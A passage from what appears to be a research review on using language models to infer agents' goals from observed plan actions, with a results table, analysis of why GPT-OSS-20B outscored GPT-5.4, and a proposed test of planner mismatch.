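| Landmarks | 45% (39%) | 69% (64%) | 99% (89%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% (28%) | 77% (54%) | 97% (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (15%) | 45% (32%) | 79% (66%) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (16%) | 36% (23%) | 45% (32%) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% (3%) | 7% (6%) | 25% (24%) |

GPT-OSS-20B's apparent lead when few actions have been observed comes partly from naming more goals, 4.9 on average against 1.3 for the landmark recogniser. With all the actions observed, it did about as well as the landmark recogniser. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, and Qwen 3.5-9B often returned no answer.

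Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000. The ranking may therefore depend more on how much each model reasoned before answering than on how well it can recognise goals.

The prompt also omitted the fact that some actions might be missing. A model could see an agent put down a block it had apparently never picked up. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes called such sequences impossible and refused to answer, and in one case GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score. These errors came from a false assumption about what the observer could see, not about how the agent planned.

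The agents' plans came from the standard benchmark, whose limited variety Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise. Gusmão and colleagues excluded incorrect observations and did not vary the planner.

### An untested mismatch

Nobody seems to have tested a language model observer on agents whose planners were deliberately varied while their goals stayed the same. The closest evidence concerns human decisions, which Liu and colleagues (2025) compared with the predictions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. The models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. The models' inferences from other people's decisions correlated highly with those that people draw, so the models seem to share people's expectation that others act rationally. This is a planner mismatch, but the comparison does not show how often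 it leads a model to infer the wrong goal. The models are also old, and newer ones may expect more mistakes.

In Gusmão and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-20B often worked out what the observed actions had achieved and looked for the goal that fitted best. That approach doesn't depend on the agent taking a short route, so it might tolerate detours. But the model sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one, and an agent that stops to replan or builds things in an unusual order could cause the same error.

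Suitable test agents exist, such as those in *GRAIL* that have a favourite route or make pointless turns. Giving their paths to a current language model would show whether it can detect such habits from a few examples or needs a description of them first.
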